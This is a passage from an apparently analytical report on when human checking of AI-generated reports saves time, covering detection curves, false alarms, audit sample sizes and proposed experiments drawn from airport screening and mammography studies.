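A detection ceiling below 1 reduces the value of a check at every speed. With a ceiling of 80% and no start-up time, the minimum prevalence for a worthwhile check rises from 0.85% to 1.06%. At a prevalence of 2%, any check shorter than about 7.2 minutes is still worthwhile, so a low ceiling by itself does not make any speed too fast. But adding two minutes of start-up time eliminates the half-minute gain, and no speed is worthwhile. With that start-up time, a check would be worthwhile only if the ceiling were at least 92% at the same prevalence, or if the prevalence were at least 2.3% with the ceiling still at 80%. If reviewers' judgement fails on AI errors as often as some of the experiments suggest, the ceiling would be around 50% and the prevalence would have to be at least 3.7%.

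The effect of false alarms depends on when they happen. If the checker makes them while searching, at the same rate as finding errors, they make the search less valuable, but its first moments are no worse than the rest. Suppose a long check would wrongly reject 10% of correct reports and each rejection wastes 15 minutes. If 2% of reports contain errors and checking has no start-up time, any check shorter than about 8.4 minutes is still worthwhile.

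A checker who judges by appearance may reject 10% of correct reports after a glance. These rejections add an expected loss of 0.98 × 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 minutes to every check, which has the same effect as start-up time. The check then saves more time than it uses only if it takes between about 1.4 and 7.9 minutes, or roughly 8 to 43 reports an hour. Adding two minutes of start-up time would make the check a net loss of time at every speed.

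The cost of a false alarm varies a great deal. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food-aid payments, assumes a person needs five minutes to check each possible error the AI flags, whether or not the error is real. Doubling that time doubles the cost of a review that relies on the flags alone.

A false alarm does far more harm when a checker "corrects" something that was right, because that creates a new error. Lijo's discussion includes only the repair time that a false alarm wastes. But if the new error goes out with the report, F is about as large as c. With F at 600 minutes and no start-up time, wrongly changing one in 230 correct reports would cancel the entire 2.5-minute gain from a check at 2% prevalence. Requiring checkers to query a suspicious figure instead of changing it could therefore be worth more than extra checking time.

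### How long reviews take on professional tasks

Reviews of substantial work take much longer than five or ten minutes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI built from real professional work in 44 occupations, estimated review times for 220 tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess the result. At that pace, a reviewer can assess about four tasks in a working day.

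The first figure comes from experts' own reports, which other experts validated. The second comes from software that timed each grader's first assessment of a task, so it includes time spent understanding the task. The graders were comparing two or more pieces of work, so someone reviewing a single draft might be quicker.

Review time takes away most of the AI's speed advantage. GPT-5, the best of the four OpenAI models in the analysis, produced a draft 90 times as fast as an expert. But an expert who reviewed each draft, and redid the task whenever the draft was no better than a human's, would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose drafts beat the human's 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than working alone. A model about as fast as GPT-5 would need to beat the human's draft about 28% of the time to save any time.

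It is pessimistic to assume that every failed draft must be redone from scratch, since many need only small repairs. Lijo puts the possible speed-up with GPT-5 between 1.12 and 3.56 times, depending on how much work the failures take to fix. Even if every draft were perfect, the speed-up could not exceed 3.56 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) found that on the same 220 tasks, experts working with AI took about 23% less time than experts working alone, including review and correction, which is a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

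These figures also show how much time an error must waste for such a review to be worthwhile. Other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a human's work, and judged about 29% of them unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic. If 61% of drafts lost, about 18% of all drafts were unfit. A reviewer who caught every unfit draft would break even if each catch saved about 10 hours. If the repair meant redoing the task from scratch, an error that got through would have to waste about 17 hours for the review to break even.

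A reviewer looking only for the catastrophic drafts, about 1.8% of the total, would need each catch to save about 100 hours. Preventing harm to a patient could easily be worth more than that, but preventing a bad insult to a customer might not be. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Newer models probably produce fewer unfit drafts, so each catch would have to save more time unless review also becomes faster.

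The ratio of review time to production time also differs between kinds of work. Ahuja argues that using AI with full human review is worthwhile when checking takes much less time than producing, as in copying fields from a fund document, but not when checking takes nearly as long as making the decision oneself.

### Uncertain costs and who bears them

The break-even rate is sensitive to the cost of an escaped error, which is usually the least certain number in the formula. The example with two minutes of start-up and a prevalence of 2% assumes a cost of 600 minutes, which gives a break-even rate of 14 reports an hour. If the cost is 1,200 minutes, the rate rises to 23. If it is less than about 555 minutes, checking isn't worthwhile at any speed.

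One way round this is to calculate the error cost c at which the decision would change, and ask whether the real cost is likely to be higher. Lijo does this for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner, but their error rate was 14 to 25 percentage points higher. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer could be corrected in less than about 48 minutes. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually cost a firm more than that, so the firm does not need a precise estimate of c.

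The checker and the organisation may also lose different amounts of time to an escaped error. If the organisation loses 600 minutes but the checker only 60, the checker's own threshold is a prevalence of 5 ÷ (60 − 10) = 10%. At a prevalence of 5%, this checker would do best to check nothing, while the organisation would want almost nine minutes of checking per report, excluding start-up time. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show that because of this mismatch, AI can reduce the value of someone's work to their employer even without any bias or mistaken belief. They also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can lead one worker to check carefully and another not to check at all.

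A busy team has a further reason to check less, since each minute of review delays other work. If each minute of review causes two minutes of delay, the checker's time becomes three times as expensive and q† rises from 0.85% to 2.5%. In one calculation in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), an increase in risky drafts lengthened the queue, which raised the error risk at which a reviewer should check a draft from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers would therefore let more doubtful drafts through unchecked just when such drafts were more common.

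Escaped errors can also lengthen the queue when they come back as rework. In another of their examples, a task took an average of 0.85 hours with AI, including rework, compared with 1 hour by hand. Waits were still longer with AI unless the workload was heavy enough to keep a manual team busy at least about 76% of the time, because an occasional long repair held up every task behind it. The cost c should therefore include these delays as well as the repair time.

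### How many clean audits justify stopping

An organisation can stop checking once the error rate is below the threshold, but it has to find out the error rate first. A run of audits without errors is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate were 0.85%, 100 reports in a row would be correct about 43% of the time. Lijo gives a rule for 95% confidence that the rate is below q†:

clean audits needed ≈ 3 ÷ q†

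With a q† of 0.85%, that comes to 352 reports, all correct. If two minutes of start-up time raise q† to 1.85%, 161 are enough. Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer had a break-even error rate of 4.5%, which requires about 67 correct drafts. It had 140, but they covered only 20 sets of filings and so were not fully independent.

The rule assumes that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the organisation needs about 441 clean reports instead of 352. If every auditor misses some kinds of error, no number of clean reports can rule those errors out. The rule also assumes that future reports will resemble the audited ones, so the organisation has to start again when it adopts a new model or takes on a new kind of task.

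A model with an error rate of 0.42%, half the threshold, would produce 352 correct reports in a row only 22% of the time, so the test would usually fail a model that meets the threshold. At 20 minutes each, 352 audits also take about 117 hours. If the organisation then stops ordinary checks and saves 6.3 minutes per report, it recovers that time after about 1,100 reports. An organisation that produces 50 such reports a year would do better to keep checking, or to accept that it does not know the error rate.

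### Value and harm outside the formula

A check can prevent errors as well as catch them. The employee who prompts a language model and passes on the result might take more care if a colleague will read the draft, though the prospect of a check does not affect the model itself. If that prospect reduced the prevalence of errors from 3% to 2%, it would save about six minutes per report, twelve times the direct gain from the best check with two minutes of start-up. Randomly checking only some of the reports might have the same effect. But the size of the effect is a guess, and it would probably fade if people noticed that the checks were superficial.

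An organisation can also learn from checks how reliable its AI is, but only if the checks are thorough. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, which may be a small share of the total. In 1,000 reports with an error prevalence of 2%, reviewers who spend three minutes on each report, including two on start-up, find about 4 of the 20 errors. A manager who assumed they had found every error would estimate the prevalence at 0.4%, well below q†, and might cut checking further. A thorough check of 100 randomly chosen reports would find only about two errors, but it would give a much better estimate.

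Accountability can change the calculation by making someone read the report. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. If someone has to understand a report in order to sign it, the two minutes of start-up are unavoidable, and further searching saves more time than it takes whenever the prevalence exceeds 0.85%. At 1.5%, where a voluntary check would take more time than it saves, the signatory should search for another 2.9 minutes and would save one minute on balance. Accountability is much less useful if the signatory has no time to search. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they don't really control.

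The most serious omission may be false assurance, because people who receive a report marked as checked may stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose 2% of reports contain an error and, without a check, readers would catch half of these errors before they did any harm, so that 1% of reports caused trouble. If the mark makes readers catch none, a 4.2-minute check, which finds 36% of the errors, leaves 1.3% of reports causing trouble. That is worse than no check, although the original formula had the check breaking even. At the best pace of 6.3 minutes, the share falls only to 0.85%, which saves less than a minute of trouble per report compared with no check. Telling readers what the reviewer checked, such as the figures but not the legal citations, would give them a reason to keep looking at the rest.

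## Experiments that could estimate the break-even rate

The previous section's formula needs a detection curve, a false-alarm rate and the costs of errors. For people checking AI output, the curve is the hardest part to obtain. Measuring it requires randomly assigning how long each reviewer spends on each item, because reviewers who choose their own pace spend longer on some items for reasons that also affect what they catch.

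A workable experiment could give reviewers two-page market reports, each with a folder of source documents. Each report would contain either no error or one known error. Reviewers would mark any passage they think is wrong, and an error would count as caught only if they marked the passage containing it.

### Choosing the times

A computer assigns each reviewer 1, 3, 6, 12 or 40 minutes per report, and a sixth group of reports gets no check. The short checks show any start-up time. Forty minutes approximates unlimited time and shows the ceiling, so a pilot should confirm that 80 minutes would add almost nothing. The unchecked reports show how much trouble errors cause without review.

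A narrower range of times could leave the main question unanswered. These two invented detection curves are almost identical at six and eight minutes:

| Time per report | No start-up, κ of 8.3 minutes, ceiling 100% | Start-up of 2 minutes, κ of 3 minutes, ceiling 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 21% | 0% |
| 6 minutes | 51% | 52% |
| 8 minutes | 62% | 61% |
| 40 minutes | 99% | 70% |

With the previous section's costs and a prevalence of 2%, no pace is too fast on the first curve, while the break-even rate on the second is about 15 reports an hour. Testing more reviewers at six and eight minutes per report would hardly help to decide between the two curves.

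Reviewers given 12 minutes may stop reading after three, so the software should record which sources they open. Typing is a poor measure of effort, because in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 43% on tasks where they didn't. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of task. The main analysis should still compare all reviewers by the time they were given, because leaving out those who stopped early would bring back the problem of self-chosen pace.

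### Crossing time with other conditions

The experiment also varies four other things:

- **Plausibility:** half of the errors look wrong, such as a market share above 100%, and half fit their context.
- **Access to sources:** reviewers can open the source folder for half of the reports.
- **Authorship:** a human analyst wrote half of the reports and an AI model wrote the rest.
- **Prevalence:** most reviewers find errors in 20% of their reports, and a separate group finds them in 2%. This has to vary between people because they learn from many reports how common errors are.

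Authorship is the hardest of these to test fairly. An analyst and an AI model could write reports from the same sources, and researchers could keep the pairs that contain the same kind of error, such as a figure from the wrong year, in a similar place. They should not match errors by how often pilot reviewers catch them, since that would remove the difference they are looking for.

Unless human and AI errors are matched for difficulty, an experiment can't separate the effect of who made an error from the effect of how hard it is to spot. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes 1,760 paired readings of mammograms, in which a second reader followed a human or AI first reader. The 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed averaged 16.2 mm across, while the eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm. If second readers caught fewer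 of the AI's misses, the reason could be that those tumours were smaller.

Reviewers' beliefs about authorship also matter, as the Greek teachers' marks showed. Researchers could randomly label reports as human or AI work, regardless of their actual source, and explain the deception to the reviewers afterwards.

### Results that would refute each view

If inspection curves carry over with new parameters, detection should rise with the assigned time and then level off. Researchers can fit the curve to the results at 1, 3, 12 and 40 minutes and predict the result at 6. With a κ of 5 minutes, a start-up time of 2 minutes and a ceiling of 80%, the prediction is 44%. A straight line between the 3-minute and 12-minute results would give 33%. A result near 33% would count against the exponential shape, and no rise at all between 3 and 40 minutes would refute the claim that the curves carry over.

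If AI errors defeat judgement, reviewers should miss many plausible errors even after 40 minutes with the sources open. If they caught 95% of them, that view would be wrong for this kind of report. If they caught only half, but did no better on the matched human reports, then plausible errors would defeat judgement whether a person or an AI made them.

Testing whether reviewers decide for themselves how thoroughly to check requires an extra group who can move on whenever they like. Half of this group gets a quota of 20 reports an hour and the other half a quota of 5, which allows 12 minutes per report. If reviewers do decide for themselves, the looser quota should change little because they will stop when they feel satisfied. If they use the extra time and catch clearly more errors, that explanation is wrong for these reviewers. Telling a random half of the group the AI's true error rate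 would show whether beliefs about that rate change their checking more than the quota does.

### How many errors the study needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors at one pace and 50% at another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of errors needed at each pace is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. The rarer the errors, the more reports it takes to supply them:

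| Error prevalence | Reports per condition | Reviewer-hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,925 | 160 |
| 5% | 7,700 | 640 |
| 1% | 38,500 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 385,000 | 32,000 |

The study can use fewer than 385 errors per combination of conditions. Five inspection times and two levels each of plausibility, access and authorship make 40 combinations. With 40 errors in each, the study has 1,600 errors, and each comparison of two levels, such as human and AI authorship, uses 800 errors per level. That is enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points.

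Detecting whether one condition changes the effect of another is harder. The experiment could show that sources help more with AI errors than with human ones only if the two effects differed by about 14 points. Detecting a gap of 7 points would take four times as many errors.

At 20% prevalence, 1,600 errors require 8,000 reviews and about 1,650 reviewer-hours, or roughly 28 hours each for 60 people. The 40-minute checks take up almost two-thirds of that time. Repeating the design at 2% prevalence would take another 16,500 hours, so researchers need a less time-consuming way to study rare errors.

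The most practical approach is to plant errors at 20% prevalence and measure a correction for rarity at a single inspection time. Measuring that correction with 200 errors at 2% prevalence and six minutes per report takes 1,000 hours and can reveal a drop in the detection rate of about 12 percentage points. The drop in the mammography study was larger.

An experiment that tests only one checking time can't show whether detection fell because reviewers stopped searching sooner or because they demanded more evidence before flagging an error. Longer checks would recover far more of the loss if reviewers had stopped sooner, so researchers should calculate the break-even rate under both assumptions.

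Sharing the work among more reviewers shortens the study without reducing the total hours. Fifty people could check 38,500 reports in about 64 hours each, but each would encounter only about eight errors. Because some people catch more errors than others, judgements by the same person are not independent. If differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation in detection and each reviewer encounters 10 errors, comparing groups of different people requires 45% more errors, about 560 per condition instead of 385. Having each reviewer work at several paces avoids much of this increase.

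The analysis has to allow for these differences too. Lijo simulated studies in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks. The 95% intervals that treated tasks as independent contained the true effect only 88% of the time. Intervals from a method that left out one worker at a time contained it 95% of the time.

Choosing the times adaptively can save far more. After a first round of reviews, researchers can assign most of the remaining reviews to the times at which the curves that still fit differ most. For the two invented curves, those times are 2 and 40 minutes. If the curve without start-up time were correct, reviewers would have less than a 5% chance of missing all of 13 errors at two minutes, so even 13 errors could help distinguish the curves. Researchers should write down the rule for changing the times before the study begins.

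### From counts of errors to a break-even rate

For any time t longer than the start-up time, the model to fit is

detection = ceiling × (1 − e^(−(t − start-up time)/κ))

Each reviewer and each error gets its own adjustment to κ and the ceiling. The model pulls these adjustments towards the average when there is little data, so that a reviewer who catches three errors out of three doesn't get a ceiling of 100%. The adjustments for errors matter because a mixture of easy and very hard errors can look like a ceiling.

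The correct reports give the false-alarm rate, again at each time, and the experiment should include many of them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* measures a checker's ability to tell faulty cases from correct ones as the distance between the average suspicion scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. With 100 faulty and 100 correct cases, this measure has a standard error of about 0.25. Adding 300 correct cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, because the false-alarm rate is the harder part to estimate when false alarms are rare.

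The share of defects that inspectors catch depends partly on how many good parts they reject. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, a study at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, reports that 82 working inspectors rejected 85% of defective weapons parts, slightly above the industry average of 80%. They also rejected 35% of the good parts. If the inspectors' suspicion was normally distributed with equal spread for good and defective parts, they would have caught only about 41% of the defects if they had rejected just 5% of the good parts.

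The last step is to put the curve and the false-alarm rate into the net-value formula from the previous section. Researchers should draw thousands of combinations of κ, ceiling, start-up time and false-alarm rate that fit the data, and calculate the break-even rate for each, because using only the best estimates would hide how uncertain the result is.

Suppose the true κ is 5 minutes, the start-up time is 2 minutes, the ceiling is 80% and there are no false alarms. In the best case, where all reviewers and errors are alike, 320 errors at each of the five times would give 95% intervals of about 3.8 to 6.2 minutes for κ and 1.6 to 2.4 minutes for start-up time. With the previous section's costs, the break-even rate at 5% prevalence would be 23 reports an hour, with an interval of about 20 to 28, which is precise enough to set a quota.

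At 2.5% prevalence, the same data would be much less useful. The best pace would save an estimated half a minute per report, with an interval from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.1 minutes. Some of the combinations would then have no break-even rate, because checking would not save time at any speed. Researchers should report how often this happens instead of averaging only the combinations that produce a rate.

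The experiments also need to measure working time, which varies widely. Lijo calculates that a study by the AI evaluation group METR, with 246 software tasks and 16 developers, could reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in working time. Detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 tasks.

### Planting errors in live work

Threat image projection, the airport system that adds false weapons to X-rays of real bags, is a field version of such a test. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors. The UK regulates the system's use for cabin baggage, and the defence company QinetiQ checks image quality for the aviation authorities, according to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

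*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed almost 1.2 million images of false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system aimed to put a false threat into 2.9% of bags. Screeners who caught more of the false threats also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. But screeners caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so their detection rate for false threats overstated how well they detect real ones.

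Measuring individual reviewers this way would take a long time. Buser and colleagues found that screeners needed to see an average of 125 false threats each before about 70% of the variation in their scores reflected real differences between them. At 2.9% prevalence and five minutes per report, a reviewer of AI reports would need about 360 hours to see that many planted errors. A field trial is better suited to comparing quotas across a whole team.

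For such a trial, a computer could assign each reviewer a new quota every week. Comparing two quotas with 385 planted errors each would take about 26,600 reports, or 27 working days for a team that handles 1,000 reports a day. Reviewers could still divide their time unevenly among reports, so the trial would measure the effect of the quota rather than the effect of the time spent on each report. The quota's effect is more useful to a manager choosing a quota.

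A planted error could reach a customer. At the airport, screeners who reported a false threat had to examine the bag again without it. For reports, the software could keep the original in a separate file and show the reviewer a copy containing the planted error. After the reviewer finishes, the software would reveal the error, whether or not the reviewer caught it. It would then delete the copy and return the original for approval.

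Reviewers edit reports but not X-ray images, so the software has to transfer the reviewer's other corrections to the original report, and the reviewer should confirm the transfer. The software should also hold back any report that still contains a planted sentence. Someone outside the team should check daily that the number of planted errors removed equals the number planted. Urgent reports, and errors that could injure someone, should stay out of the trial.

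Buser and colleagues had no usable false-alarm data from airports because the system counted all rejected bags together, including those with forbidden liquids. A review tool should therefore record the reason for each rejection, and an expert should check a random sample of the rejections.

### Reviewers who know they are being tested

People may concentrate more during a test, or look for planted errors instead of real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), screeners rated 600 projected images and considered about a third of them unrealistic. The share was 65% when the false threat lay among loose items in a tray, but 8% when it was in a bag. Before a trial of AI reports, researchers could ask people who won't take part to tell planted errors from real ones, then discard the planted errors that are easy to recognise.

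A laboratory test can also make people less careful. One participant told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so did not seem worth as much effort.

The best remedy is to use the same cases in a test and in normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did this with mammograms in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (2013), adding them to normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed more of the cancers in normal work than in the test. Repeating this with AI reports would show how much a laboratory curve has to change to describe normal work, though it would not separate the effect of rarity from that of being tested.

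### Experts, long shifts and changing models

Online volunteers are cheap, but they may lack the knowledge to judge an error or the habits of people who check reports for a living. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes how Sandia recruited inspectors from five nuclear weapons sites who routinely inspected parts and had at least a year's experience. After training to 90% accuracy, they judged real foil tabs, taking about a minute over each. They also named the defects they saw and rated their confidence.

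Even so, the inspectors said their daily job was more demanding than the test. A second inspection of the uncertain parts was neither effective nor efficient in the full results, although the early results had suggested it might improve accuracy. A study of AI reports should recruit working reviewers in the same way, and its analysts should not draw conclusions from the first few sites.

Short sessions can hide fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. EU rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. Someone who reviews reports all day should therefore take part for whole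 days, with the assigned times in random order so the longest checks don't all come when people are tired.

Reviewers' skills may also change over months. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain the fall, but an inspection-rate curve measured in a reviewer's first week with AI may not hold a year later.

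The AI model is likely to change too. A laboratory study can avoid this by saving all its reports before it begins, but its results will then describe an older model's errors. Estimating a separate curve for each kind of error keeps the results useful for longer. If a new model invents fewer quotations but misreads just as many contracts, researchers can adjust the mix of errors without repeating the experiment. They would still need to test a small set of reports from each new model, in case the same kinds of error have become harder to catch.

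### What recent studies already supply

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this design:

| Study | Varied at random | Who set the time | Missing for a detection curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | AI explanations | Reviewers | Assigned times, matched human work |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Order of correct code, silent defects and blatant defects | Reviewers | Assigned times, rare errors |
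| Beck and colleagues | Early errors, correction work, bonus | Reviewers | Assigned times, rare errors |
| Goulas and colleagues | Author label, direction of the unfair mark | Reviewers | Assigned times, any real search |
| Lijo | Number of look-ups, stated error rate | Experimenter | Human reviewers |

None of these studies gave people different amounts of time to check AI output, so the curve has not been measured. They also didn't test people on sets where as few as 2% of items contained errors, or with matched human and AI errors. Lijo adds that nobody has tested whether making AI output easier to verify reduces both escaped errors and total working time. An ordinary two-group trial with an audit could test that.

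The cheapest way to start would be to repeat the experiment by Beck and colleagues with time limits. Their 2,784 workers judged about 11,100 wrong figures in the tables that counted. Dividing the same number among five limits, from ten seconds to five minutes, would give more than 2,200 at each limit, enough to detect differences of about 4 percentage points before allowing for differences between workers. The original workers were paid a fixed £1.95 each, or about £5,400 in total, though the longer limits would cost more. A small research group could afford to produce a first detection curve for people checking AI output this way.
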